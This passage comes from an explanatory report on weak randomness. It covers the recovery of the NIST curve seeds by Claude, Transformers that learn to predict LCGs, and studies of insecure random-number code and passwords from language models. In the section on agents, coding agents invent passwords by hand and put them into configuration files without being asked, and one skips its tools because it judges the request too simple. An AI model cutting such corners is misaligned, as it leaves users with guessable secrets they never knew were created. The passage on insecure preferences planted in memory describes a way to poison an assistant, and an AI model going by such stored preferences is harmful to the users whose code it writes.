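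Memory errors may dominate partly because they are easier to confirm. A model can run the program on a suspicious input, and a checking tool will report the faulty memory access. A predictable key causes no crash and looks like any other key, so the model has to prove the flaw by tracing the code or by rebuilding the attack, as the finder of the sm-crypto flaw did.

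## Recognising a generator from its output

Someone who has a generator's output but not its code must first work out what kind of generator produced it. In October 2026 an AI model did this for some of the most closely studied numbers in cryptography, whose origin had been unknown for more than 25 years.

### The numbers behind the NIST curves

Elliptic-curve signatures such as ECDSA need a curve to calculate on, and most programs use one from a published standard. In 2000 NIST published five curves called P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521. They have the form

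*y*² ≡ *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a prime number whose length in bits appears in the name. To get *b*, the designers started from an arbitrary 160-bit value and hashed it with SHA-1. The standard calls this value a seed, but it isn't the starting value of a PRNG, so "curve seed" is a clearer name.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the curve seeds without saying where they came from. The hash prevented the agency from choosing *b* directly, but the agency could have tried seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that people had some reason to be suspicious, because the NSA had put a backdoor into the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG.

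Jerry Solinas of the NSA told the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that he made the curve seeds by hashing a humorous English message, supposedly something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but had forgotten the exact wording. According to Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, the engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the original message in 2023, or triple that if the winner donated it to a nonprofit. People who searched for the phrase found nothing.

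### From zero bits to a date

*Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the phrase. The model solved it in less than half an hour, according to *Claude за полчаса раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ, которую не могли разгадать* (Antipov, 2026).

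Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, summarises Anthropic's account of the method. Claude guessed that the NSA's program had used a random number function from a 1990s C library. It wrote a scanner to check whether pieces of each curve seed looked like consecutive outputs of such a function. When it split the seeds into 32-bit words, it noticed that in some seeds every word began with a zero.

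A random 160-bit value has five 32-bit words, and the chance that all five begin with a zero bit is 1 in 32. NIST had published ten curve seeds, five for the curves above and five for a family called binary curves. The probability that at least four of ten random values show this pattern is 1 in 5,810, the figure Anthropic gives.

The function lrand48 would explain the zeros. It belongs to the drand48 family of LCGs and returns the top 31 bits of the 48-bit state, so when a program stores the result in 32 bits, the first bit is always zero.

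Odds of 1 in 5,810 are only a lead, because a program that checks thousands of patterns is likely to find one this unlikely by chance. State recovery is a much stronger test. One 31-bit output leaves 17 bits of the state unknown, so there are 131,072 possible states, each of which determines the next four words. If one of them matches all four, coincidence is no longer a reasonable explanation.

The zeros appeared only in curve seeds for binary curves. The curve seed for P-256 is C49D3608 86E70493 6A6678E1 139D26B7 819F7E90. In binary, three of these words begin with a 1, so they can't be whole outputs of lrand48. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) explains that the program drew one byte at a time for the five main curves, so each curve seed took 20 steps of the generator. He says the function was drand48, while Owen and Antipov say it was lrand48.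 Both functions use the same generator and differ only in how much of its state they return.

Each byte reveals only eight bits of the 48-bit state, but 20 bytes contain 160 bits of information about it, more than enough for the lattice methods that attackers use on truncated LCGs. Claude used one of these, the LLL algorithm, to recover the states.

It then ran the generator backwards to find its starting state. The seeding function srand48 always sets the lowest 16 bits of the state to the same value, so a possible starting state is easy to recognise. But those bits also return to that value every 65,536 steps, producing false starts. The curve seed for P-224 lies about 140,500 steps into the generator's run, so a backward search passes two false starts before it reaches the true one. The other 32 bits distinguish the true start, where they hold a clock reading, in seconds since 1970, that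 falls in 1997 or 1998. A random 32-bit number would fall in those two years only 1.5% of the time.

Valsorda lists the clock reading for each curve, and how many candidates the program had tried when it reached the curve seed that NIST published:

| Curve | Clock reading (UTC) | Position of the published curve seed |
|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th |
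| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th |

The positions are high because most candidates failed. The program hashed each one, built the curve, and moved on to the next 20 bytes if the curve did not meet the standard's conditions.

### Checking the answer

Valsorda reimplemented the procedure in Go and confirmed the result. He then paid the $36,864 bounty, and Anthropic's team gave it to the Internet Security Research Group, which runs the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt.

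A match by chance is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2^26 possible clock readings. Trying 7,026 candidates for each reading gives about 2^39 values, and the probability that any of them would match a given 160-bit number is about 2^−121.

The search would have been easy for anyone who had thought of the right procedure. The curve seed for P-192 was only the 139th candidate, so checking every second of both years takes about 175 billion steps of the generator. A machine that performs a billion steps a second can do this in about three minutes. It doesn't have to examine any curves, because it can compare the generator's bytes directly with the published value.

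The hard part was therefore thinking of the procedure. Owen notes that earlier searchers, including some at Anthropic, had followed the story about the phrase. The employee left that story out of the question, so the model wasn't given a false lead, although a single run can't show whether the model would have followed it.

Cook regards the discovery as mostly brute force, with some cleverness in deciding what to try. That undervalues the lattice step, which made it possible to recover the states without searching through clock readings. But he is right that the model used known methods. Its contribution was to connect them to a problem that people had been approaching differently.

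### What remains unexplained

The generator also produced usable curve seeds that nobody published. Valsorda found that the program seems to have applied one extra condition on the number of points on the curve, but that still leaves 21 acceptable candidates. NIST published five of them and another standard, ANSI X9.62, published five more. The program skipped the other eleven, including the 876th candidate in the run that produced P-256.

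Valsorda considered two explanations. The program may have used the same generator while testing candidates, which would have consumed some outputs and skipped some curve seeds, but the gaps are irregular. Alternatively, a bug in one of its calculations may have given the wrong answer about half the time. In 1997 these calculations were at the limit of what researchers could do.

Four of the five binary-curve seeds trace back to clock values that correspond to February 1984, long before anyone designed the curves. Doubling the values gives 17 April 1998, so Anthropic suggests that the program halved the clock value. Claude could not explain the fifth seed, which belongs to the curve B-163.

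Each curve also has a published base point, from which users calculate their public keys. Claude traced the base point of P-192 to the generator in FreeLIP, a software library by the mathematician Arjen Lenstra. Claude didn't find the origin of the other four base points.

### Why the discovery breaks nothing

NIST printed the curve seeds in the standard so that anyone could check how *b* followed from them, and users' private keys come from separate random numbers. If the NSA had used this generator to make a key, the key would have been easy to guess, because there were only 2^26 possible clock readings. For public seeds, that small number is reassuring because it limits how freely the agency could have chosen them.

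Someone who can choose among 2^*f* curve seeds can expect to find a weak curve only if at least about one curve in 2^*f* is weak. Valsorda assumes generously that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 acceptable candidates. The choice of second gives 26 bits and the choice of candidate adds four, for a total of 30. The agency could then have targeted only a weakness that affects at least one curve in a billion.

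Bernstein and another cryptographer, Tanja Lange, had described a way to use 70 bits of freedom to reach a hypothetical class of much rarer weak curves. Thirty bits allow about a trillion times fewer choices than 70. Even a choice among a thousand different programs would have given the NSA only ten more bits.

The skipped candidates add little freedom of choice. Choosing between two acceptable candidates for P-256 gives one bit, and choosing among four for P-224 gives two. Antipov observes that none of this proves mathematically that the curves have no hidden weakness. Anthropic tells users they don't need to change anything. Valsorda goes further and now recommends the NIST curves over their main competitor, Curve25519, which Bernstein designed.

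### Networks that predict an LCG

Claude identified the generator by reasoning about how a programmer might have written the program. Other researchers have trained neural networks directly on generators' outputs, without giving the networks any information about the algorithm.

In 2021, Mostafa Hassan of the security company NCC Group trained neural networks to predict the outputs of xorshift128 and the Mersenne Twister. These generators are easy for a network to learn because the relationship between outputs never changes. For example, every bit of an xorshift128 output is the XOR of a few bits from the outputs one and four places earlier. A network that learns which bits to combine can predict every sequence from that generator. Attackers already knew these relationships and could use them without training a network.

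An LCG is harder to learn if its constants change from one sequence to the next. In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on many LCGs with different multipliers and increments. They then tested the networks on multipliers and increments left out of the training data. To succeed, a network had to work out each new rule from the outputs it was shown, because memorising sequences would not help.

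When the modulus stayed the same at 2,048, the network needed only one layer and one attention head, the component that determines which earlier numbers affect the next prediction. For larger fixed moduli, the researchers trained a separate two-layer network for each power of two from 2^16 to 2^32. The network for 2^32 reached 100% accuracy on the test sequences after 21.8 hours of training on four A100 graphics processors.

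The number of outputs a network needed for accurate prediction grew roughly with the fourth root of the modulus, so raising the modulus from 2^16 to 2^32 multiplied that number by about 16. Multipliers chosen for good statistical quality made the early predictions worse, but the network reached full accuracy after the same number of outputs.

### What the networks learn

Tao and colleagues also examined how the networks made their predictions. The networks had learned to use the main weakness of LCGs with a power-of-two modulus, which is that the low bits repeat quickly.

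The toy generator from the earlier sections shows how this works. Starting from 7, it gives

7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, ...

The lowest three bits of each number repeat every eight steps, so the next number has the same lowest three bits as the 7 at the beginning, which is 0111 in binary. The top bit repeats only every sixteen steps and flips after eight, so it changes from 0 to 1. This gives 1111, or 15, which is the actual next number. Flipping the top bit of 6 gives the number after that, 14. These predictions don't require knowing the multiplier or the increment.

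The networks did something similar with shorter stretches of output. To predict the next number, they copied the low bits from an earlier one, going back by the largest power of two that fitted into the sequence so far. They computed the high bits by combining numbers from several other places. Their accuracy jumped each time the number of outputs doubled (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on), because they could then copy one more bit.

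When the researchers let the network use only the most important earlier number, it could still copy the low bits but could no longer predict the high ones. This is good evidence that the network used the method they describe.

A network can also learn to handle a modulus it never saw in training, but this is much harder. The network needed at least three layers, and Tao and colleagues succeeded only for moduli up to 2^16. For moduli of that size, they used networks with six layers and trained them for 85 hours on one H100 processor.

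One attention head in such a network attended to the largest numbers in the sequence and used them to estimate the modulus. The researchers confirmed this by giving the network a sequence with modulus 2,048 and replacing the head's signal with one from a sequence with modulus 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

A rough estimate of the modulus is enough. In one case the largest number so far was about 2,033, and the network had found that the lowest five bits repeated, so the modulus had to be a multiple of 2^5 = 32. Dividing 2,033 by 32 gives about 63.5, which rounds up to 64, and 64 × 32 = 2,048 is the correct modulus. Tao and colleagues suggest that the network does something like this, but they could not determine exactly how it computes the higher digits.

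### Scrambled outputs

*Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) extended this work to the PCG family, which are LCGs that scramble or shorten their outputs. It used moduli from 2^14 to 2^22. The network for modulus 2^22 had 52 million parameters and trained on about 5.4 billion numbers.

The networks again predicted sequences with multipliers and increments that were not in their training data. Memorisation can't explain this, because for a modulus of 2^16 the training data covered about 0.2% of the more than 500 million valid combinations of multiplier and increment. To reach 90% accuracy, the networks needed a number of outputs equal to about half the square root of the modulus, which is 128 for 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22.

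When a small generator with a modulus of 2^16 showed only the top bit of each state, a network still predicted the next bit with 95% accuracy after about 256 outputs, compared with 50% for guessing.

In one experiment, a network came close to recognising generators from their output. Researchers trained it on four kinds of generator mixed together, without labels. After 512 outputs, it predicted all four kinds with more than 90% accuracy, and activity in its middle layers differed clearly according to which kind had produced the sequence. The network had to identify the kind before it could predict, which is probably why it needed more outputs than networks trained on one kind.

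For moduli of 2^20 and above, a network made almost no progress within the researchers' training budget unless it started from one already trained on a smaller modulus and saw some of the smaller generator's sequences early on.

Tao and Barkeshli write that their networks go beyond published classical attacks, which they say require the attacker to know the modulus and multiplier. The attack on PCG64 by Bouillaguet and colleagues does require this, but Joux and Stern attacked truncated LCGs with unknown multipliers and moduli in 1998. The networks also had some advance knowledge, because their training sequences used the same modulus and scrambling as the test.

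The generators in these experiments were also tiny. An attacker who knows the constants can try all 2^22 states in about four milliseconds at a billion guesses a second. NumPy's PCG64 has a modulus of 2^128. If the square-root trend continued that far, a network would need 2^63 outputs, compared with 64 for the attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues. Producing 2^63 outputs at a billion a second would take 292 years.

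*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) analyses how a Transformer can express both LCGs and the Mersenne Twister, and its experiments include a network that simulates the twister for 16-bit numbers. But a network that can carry out an algorithm won't necessarily learn it from examples, as the training failures at 2^20 show even for a simple generator.

### Three ways to use a model

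A model can therefore attack a generator in three ways. It can predict the outputs directly, as these networks do. It can recall a published attack and run it as a program. Or it can work as an agent that guesses which generator produced the outputs, tests the guess with code and revises it.

| Method | What it needs beforehand | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Millions of sequences from the same family of generators | Large states |
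| Published attack, run as code | The name of the generator and enough outputs | Unexpected differences from the standard version |
| Agent testing hypotheses | A sample long enough to confirm a match | Generators that it never thinks of trying |

For a standard generator, the published attack is far more efficient than a neural network. Eight full outputs of an LCG are usually enough for the attack, whatever the size of the modulus, while a network needs more as the modulus grows. The attack also recovers the state, so the attacker can run the generator backwards. A network that only predicts the next number can't do this, so it could not have found the date the NSA's program started.

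A language model that knows the attack still has to run it as a short program to avoid arithmetic errors. Each step of drand48 multiplies a 48-bit number by 25,214,903,917, and one wrong digit makes every later prediction wrong.

Published attacks can fail because of small implementation details, such as the programming error in PHP's Mersenne Twister or the reversed order of V8's outputs. An attacker might then wrongly conclude that the program used another generator. A network trained on real output would learn these details from the data, while an agent can notice that the attack has failed and try variations.

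Recovering the curve seeds required trying many such variations. The solver had to find the right library, the number of bits the program kept at each step, the number of rejected candidates, and the halved clock. An agent can make many wrong guesses in a problem like this and still recognise the correct one. With 160 bits to match, it could test a trillion possibilities every second for a century and still have almost no chance of a false match.

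The advantage disappears when the sample is short. An agent that tries many generators will find several that fit a single six-digit code, and it needs more output to tell which is right.

A failed search is also hard to interpret. The model that explained four binary-curve seeds could not explain the B-163 seed, which may come from a different generator, from the same generator with the bytes stored differently, or from no generator.

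The curve seeds are one famous success, so they don't show how often agents recognise a generator. Security benchmarks could give a success rate, but they commonly group random number puzzles with attacks on ciphers and signatures in a single cryptography score. These puzzles are also easier in some respects, because they often include the source code and the solver knows that a solution exists. Claude had neither the NSA's program nor any assurance that the curve seeds came from a weak generator.

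### Why a properly seeded CSPRNG is out of reach

All three methods depend on a pattern that connects the outputs. The networks used low bits that repeat, lattice attacks use multiplication by a constant, and attacks on the Mersenne Twister use linear equations. A CSPRNG is designed to leave no pattern that anyone can feasibly find.

One common design uses a block cipher, an algorithm that scrambles a block of data with a secret key. The generator encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and outputs the results. According to Heninger's lecture slides on random number generators, if the cipher behaves like a random function to anyone without the key, nobody can distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

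The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a neural network could predict this generator's next output noticeably better than chance. If the cipher were replaced with a truly random function, the network could do no better than chance, because the next value would have no connection to the earlier ones. An observer could then tell the cipher from a random function by watching how often the network is right, which would break the cipher. The same argument applies to an algebraic attack or an agent, because it doesn't depend on how the prediction is made.

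The guarantee holds only if the cipher is secure, and AI models have begun to find attacks on ciphers too. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of this kind. The weakened version has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, and the attack doesn't affect any system in use.

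The seed is still easier to attack than the algorithm. If the NSA's program had seeded a CSPRNG from the clock, the curve seeds would have contained no telltale zeros and the lattice method would have been useless. But anyone who guessed the design could still have searched the 63 million clock readings. A 256-bit seed from a good entropy source would have made that search impossible.

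## Weak randomness that language models produce

A language model can put weak randomness into software in two ways. It can write code that calls an unsafe generator, such as Python's `random` module, where the program needs a secure one. It can also make up a "random" value itself, such as a database password. A reviewer can spot the unsafe call by reading the code, but a made-up password looks much like one from a secure generator.

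### Code that calls the wrong generator

*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (Datta, Aljohani and Do, 2025) tested five open models on 1,404 programming tasks in eight languages. Each task targeted one weakness in the CWE catalogue and included no security advice. CWE-338, the class for weak PRNGs, was the largest group, with 152 tasks.

A detector then searched the programs for known insecure patterns. On the CWE-338 tasks, between 46.7% and 54.6% of each model's programs passed, for a total of 390 out of 760. Of the twelve most common classes, every model did worst on this one. Across all 50 classes, 68% to 73% of the programs passed. With only 152 tasks per model, the gap between the best and worst model on CWE-338 could be due to chance.

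The true failure rate may be lower than these figures. The detector may have flagged harmless uses of a weak generator, as simple pattern rules do. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as insecure even if it was only incomplete or mixed code with explanation. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 34 billion parameters.

In a second experiment, the researchers showed each model the detector's findings and asked it to revise its code, a technique called reflexion. After three rounds, the average pass rate across all classes rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with most of the gain in the first round. The researchers still named CWE-338 as one of the hardest weaknesses to remove.

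### Why everyday code shows far fewer faults

Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, examined code that people had requested from ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024. They found 3,032 conversations with code that generated random numbers. After checking a detector's results by hand, they confirmed only 17 cases (0.47% of the code snippets) in which a program used a weak generator for something sensitive.

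Fifteen of the 17 cases were in Java and two were in Python. The dataset had 150 Java snippets and 2,810 Python snippets that used random numbers, so the rate was 10% for Java and less than 0.1% for Python. Perhaps people wanted Python mostly for games, simulations and data analysis, where a weak generator does no harm. The detector may also have missed cases, because it had only one rule about random numbers for Java, three for Python and none for PHP, C or C++.

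A failure rate of about half and one of about half a percent can both be accurate if they cover different sets of requests. Suppose people ask a model for 1,000 programs that use random numbers, only ten of these need a secret, and the model picks a weak generator in five of the ten. A study of all these everyday requests would report a failure rate of 0.5%, while a study of only the ten risky ones would report 50%.

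Khanmohammadi and colleagues also discarded harmless uses of weak generators by hand, while the detector in the reflexion study did not check for them. Neither study shows how often ChatGPT failed when a user needed a secret value. Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't report how many of the 3,032 conversations involved one. The tests on risky tasks are more relevant to a developer who wants a password-reset function, even though they probably exaggerate the problem.

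### Asking the model for secure code

Manolov, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested in *CIPHER* whether better instructions help. They wrote 150 cryptographic tasks for Python, each in three versions. The insecure version included bad advice, such as disabling a check for the sake of compatibility. The neutral version asked for production-ready code, and the secure version listed good practices and ruled out known mistakes. Seven models answered every prompt five times, giving 2,250 programs per model. GPT-4o judged the programs, with about 86% accuracy in a sample of 210 that the researchers checked.

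The prompt's wording made little difference overall. The judge found at least one cryptographic flaw in 76.9% of programs written from insecure prompts, 74.2% from neutral ones and 71.7% from secure ones. A secure prompt often prevented the mistake it mentioned but left others in place. These percentages are weak evidence about random number generation, because the most common flaw by far was encryption without protection against tampering.

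Two kinds of finding in the table do concern randomness. A salt is a value that a program adds to a password before hashing, so that two users with the same password get different hashes.

| Model | Weak generator | Predictable salt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 4 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 172 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 157 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 237 | 140 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 21 | 26 |
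| DeepSeek Coder 7B | 23 | 71 |

The four commercial models rarely called a weak generator, and more often used no generator where the program needed one. For each model, the judge counted between 135 and 395 hard-coded keys, which are keys written directly into the program. Anyone who reads such a program has the key, even if the key looks random.

Manolov and colleagues don't break these counts down by prompt version, so the counts can't show whether secure prompts made weak generators rarer. Some of the hard-coded keys probably came from insecure prompts that suggested them for simplicity. Many of the tasks didn't need random numbers, so dividing the counts by 2,250 would understate how often a model fails when a task does need them.

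Bad advice can also reach a model through an assistant's memory, which carries a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that storing insecure preferences raised the average rate of vulnerable code by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points. These figures cover many kinds of weakness, not just weak random numbers.

### Steering a model towards safer calls

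In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) changed the model's internal calculations instead of its instructions. Their method, CrypSteer, starts from 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. The two programs in a pair do the same job, but one makes a cryptographic mistake that the other avoids. In the pairs about randomness, one program calls a general-purpose PRNG and the other a CSPRNG.

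As a model reads a program, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers subtracted the activations for each faulty program from those for its corrected version. They scaled the differences to the same length and extracted one direction that most of them shared. While the model wrote new code, they added a fixed amount of this direction to its activations at every step. They did not change the model's weights or the user's prompt.

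CrypSteer raised the share of secure programs by 5.3 to 15.0 percentage points across ten kinds of mistake, but it helped less with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of each model's 600 programs that used a secure generator. The last column gives the results of steering with a direction built only from randomness pairs in the same language.

| Model | No steering | CrypSteer | Randomness pairs only |
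|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0 | 62.8 | 48.8 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 62.3 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.5 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 63.8 | 65.5 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite 16B | 68.7 | 70.7 | 66.0 |

The gains from CrypSteer range from 1.7 to 4.8 points. Each is small enough that chance might explain it, although all five models improved. The specialised direction made every model worse. Lu and colleagues suggest that combining many kinds of repair may bring out what the repairs share and cancel details of particular programs.

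Without steering, these small open models succeeded 58% to 69% of the time on tasks that called for a secure generator, somewhat more often than the models in the reflexion study. The remaining programs were not all clearly insecure, because they included some that mixed safe and unsafe calls or that the researchers' tool couldn't classify.

CrypSteer requires access to a model's activations, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves. It can also do harm, because subtracting the direction instead of adding it made the models write less secure code.

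### Passwords that models make up

For *Vibe Password Generation*, published in February 2026, the security company Irregular sent the request "Please generate a password" to leading models 50 times each, in a new conversation every time.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced 50 passwords, of which only 30 were different. One of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times. About half of the 50 began with a capital G, and most letters of the alphabet never appeared. None of the passwords contained the same character twice. Only about one in six truly random 16-character passwords would have no repeats, so 50 in a row is practically impossible by chance.

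Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with a lowercase v, and almost half of Gemini 3 Flash's began with k or K. Gemini 3 Pro warned users against relying on its password, but the reason it gave was that the password had passed through servers, not that it was easy to guess.

Irregular then estimated the entropy. A random choice among 70 characters gives log₂ 70, or about 6.13 bits, so 16 characters should give 98 bits. For Claude, Irregular measured how often each character appeared in each position. The first character had only 2.08 bits, and all the positions together had about 27.

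Some of GPT-5.2's output probabilities were available. In one 20-character password it generated, most characters had less than one bit of entropy, which makes them easier to guess than a coin toss. The 15th character had a 99.7% chance of being a 2. The whole password had about 20 bits of entropy, while a random password of that length would have more than 120.

Even 27 bits is probably too high for Claude. The estimate adds up the entropy of each position as if the characters were independent, but someone who has seen `G7$kL9` can often guess the rest. It also uses Shannon entropy, and the min-entropy is far lower. The most common password made up 36% of the sample, so an attacker who tried only that one would have been right more than a third of the time. That gives a min-entropy of about 1.5 bits (−log₂ 0.36).

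### Why a higher temperature does not help

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or, in these passwords, usually a single character. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it uses these probabilities to draw one at random. Training makes the probabilities match the text that usually follows, so after a request for a password, the model favours characters that make the result look like a typical strong password, whereas a secure generator gives every character the same chance.

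Better random numbers on the server wouldn't remove this bias, because the software would still be drawing from the model's uneven probabilities, just as a loaded die favours one face even when thrown fairly.

A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one character a 90% chance and another 10%, the chances become 75% and 25% at temperature 2, and about 99% and 1% at temperature 0.5. A character with a 99.7% chance and only one alternative still appears about 95% of the time at temperature 2.

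Irregular ran its main tests at a temperature of 0.7. The most common password appeared in all ten attempts at a temperature of 0, and still appeared in two of ten at 1.0, the highest value Claude accepts. Only an infinite temperature would make every token equally likely, and the model would then produce random fragments of text instead of a password.

### Why strength meters are fooled

The password manager KeePass rated one of Claude's passwords at about 100 bits of entropy, and the strength meter zxcvbn estimated that cracking it would take centuries. Such tools check a password's length, its mix of characters, and whether it contains dictionary words or common patterns. Claude's passwords are long, use a mix of characters and contain no words, so they score well.

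The meters can't measure how likely the model was to choose that string. Statistical tests on a generator's output have the same flaw, because they don't account for its seed.

Checking for repeats is also an unreliable test of password strength. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for leaked secrets, collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, while the GPT-5 models never repeated one. The GPT-5 passwords could still be weak, because a model that chose evenly among only 2^20 passwords (about a million) would produce a repeat in just 2% or so of batches of 200.

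### Agents that insert passwords unasked

Coding agents can run commands, so they could easily get a password from a secure generator, but Irregular found that they often made one up instead. Claude Code usually did so with Opus 4.5, in one case reasoning that such a simple request needed no tools. With Opus 4.6, it usually called a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password but made one up when asked to "suggest" one. Google's Gemini-CLI showed the same difference between the two words.

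Developers often don't know that an agent has created a password. When asked for a "secure" MariaDB database server, some agents tended to generate its password properly, but when asked for a MariaDB server and then for an administrator account, agents sometimes made up the password. The researchers also found made-up passwords and access keys in configuration files, scripts and a web service. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, made up a password while registering an account on a website.

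These examples show that the behaviour happens but not how often. Irregular gives no rates for the agents, and slightly different wording or a new model version can change the result.

### Could attackers build guess lists?

If each model produces some passwords much more often than others, an attacker could collect many of these and try them first. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker who has stolen a database of quickly computed password hashes could try 2^27 candidates in about 0.13 seconds. A website that blocks an account after ten wrong guesses stops nearly all of this search, but it wouldn't protect a user whose password is one of the model's ten most common.

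A password gains very little protection when an attacker doesn't know which model created it. An attacker with equally long lists of likely passwords for 40 models could try them all, which adds only log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of work.

GitGuardian tested part of this idea by using its 8,000 sample passwords to build Markov chains, simple tables that give the probability of each character based on the one before it. For new passwords, the chains identified the model that generated them 55% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 models. They identified the model's developer 65% of the time. GitGuardian also used a chain to generate new passwords in the style of Claude Opus 4.6.

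But GitGuardian didn't report how many real passwords such a list would find. A model's recognisable style narrows the search, but a chain could still need many guesses to reach a particular password. The repeated strings from Claude are stronger evidence, because a list made from one batch would probably contain many passwords from the next, at least if both came from the same prompt and settings.

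The settings seem to strongly affect which passwords a model produces. In Irregular's sample, about half of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords began with a capital G, while GitGuardian found that Claude Opus passwords always began with a lowercase letter. A list of likely passwords based on either sample could miss passwords common in the other. A convincing test would be to build a list from one set of prompts and count how many passwords it matches among those created with different prompts and by agents doing ordinary work.

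Passwords made up by language models appear in real projects. GitGuardian checked 34 million passwords that people had posted on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and classified 28,000 of them, about one in 1,200, as coming from language models. The company concluded that the problem was not widespread. About 1,800 configuration files of the type that usually stores passwords and keys contained at least one of these passwords.

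The count is uncertain because GitGuardian gives no false-alarm rate for this search. If the chains wrongly flagged one ordinary password in a thousand, there would be about 34,000 false alarms, more than the total GitGuardian reported. The company set strict thresholds to avoid this, so it probably also missed some model-generated passwords. Of 8,700 code changes that seemed to contain a password from an Anthropic model, 41 listed Claude as a co-author, which is further evidence in those cases.

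### Letting a secure generator choose

A model can avoid this weakness by calling a secure generator instead of choosing the characters itself. If a well-seeded CSPRNG picks 16 characters from the same set of 70, the password has the full 98 bits of entropy, whichever model wrote the command. Irregular recommends putting this requirement in agents' standing instructions. Since agents don't always follow instructions, it also recommends technical controls that block or replace passwords they make up.

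The password can still leak if the agent sees it. GitGuardian points out that anything in a conversation passes through the model provider's servers and may end up in a log file on the developer's computer. An agent can avoid this by writing a setup script that generates the password on the server where it will be used and stores it there without displaying it. Passwords that a model has already made up need replacing.

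## Preventing and testing for weak randomness

Programmers can avoid most of these failures by using the operating system's generator for every random number that has to stay secret. The kernel gathers the entropy and reseeds its CSPRNG, so programmers don't have to choose an algorithm or a seed.

### The safe call in each language

Most languages have a general-purpose generator for games and simulations and a separate one for secrets. The general-purpose one often has the shorter name.

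| Language | Not for secrets | Safe call |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `random` | `secrets` |
| Java | `java.util.Random`, `Math.random()` | `java.security.SecureRandom` |
| JavaScript | `Math.random()` | `crypto.getRandomValues()`, or `crypto.randomBytes()` in Node.js |
| Go | `math/rand` | `crypto/rand` |
| C | `rand()`, `drand48()` | `getrandom()` on Linux, `getentropy()` on many Unix systems, `BCryptGenRandom` on Windows |

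A good seed does not make a weak generator safe, because the outputs can still reveal its state. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi point out in *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) that the scientific package NumPy takes its default seeds from Python's `secrets` module, but none of the generators it seeds this way is cryptographically secure.

A class's name is also weak evidence that it is secure. The class in jsrsasign was called SecureRandom too, so a reviewer has to check which package supplies the class.

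Programmers can also introduce a bias when they convert random bytes to a smaller range. A byte has 256 possible values, so taking the remainder after division by 10 produces each digit from 0 to 5 slightly more often (26 times in 256) than each digit from 6 to 9 (25 times). This hardly matters in a password, but larger biases in ECDSA nonces can expose the signing key. Python's `secrets.randbelow()` and Node's `crypto.randomInt()` avoid this bias by discarding the values that would cause it.

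### Stopping when entropy is missing

jsrsasign and MicroPython both fell back on a weak generator when they found no secure one. If they had stopped with an error instead, developers would have noticed the fault the first time they ran the program. Go's `crypto/rand` has worked this way since version 1.24, crashing the program if the operating system can't supply random bytes.

NIST's standard SP 800-90C, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), similarly requires a generator to produce no output until it has a seed. If every entropy source it relies on reports a failure, the generator must stop until someone has repaired and tested a source. It may continue if a healthy source can still provide enough entropy.

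Trezor's *Lessons from the Coldcard incident* describes a stricter design. Trezor, a competitor of Coinkite, also builds its wallets on MicroPython but leaves the software generator out of the firmware. If any entropy source fails, the device will not create a wallet.

Refusing to run can cause problems, as Linux's developers found when waiting for entropy stopped some computers from starting. The owner of a new wallet can easily wait, but if a remote router doesn't start, its operator may not be able to reach it.

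SP 800-90C allows generators that seed one another on the same machine to be forked only if a reseed separates the copies before they answer any request. It forbids moving a generator's state to another physical machine through a backup, snapshot or clone. A program that gets its random bytes from the operating system every time keeps no generator state of its own, so forking can't duplicate it. But a snapshot copies any key or unused random bytes already in memory, so each virtual machine should make its keys after it starts.

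### ECDSA nonces without fresh randomness

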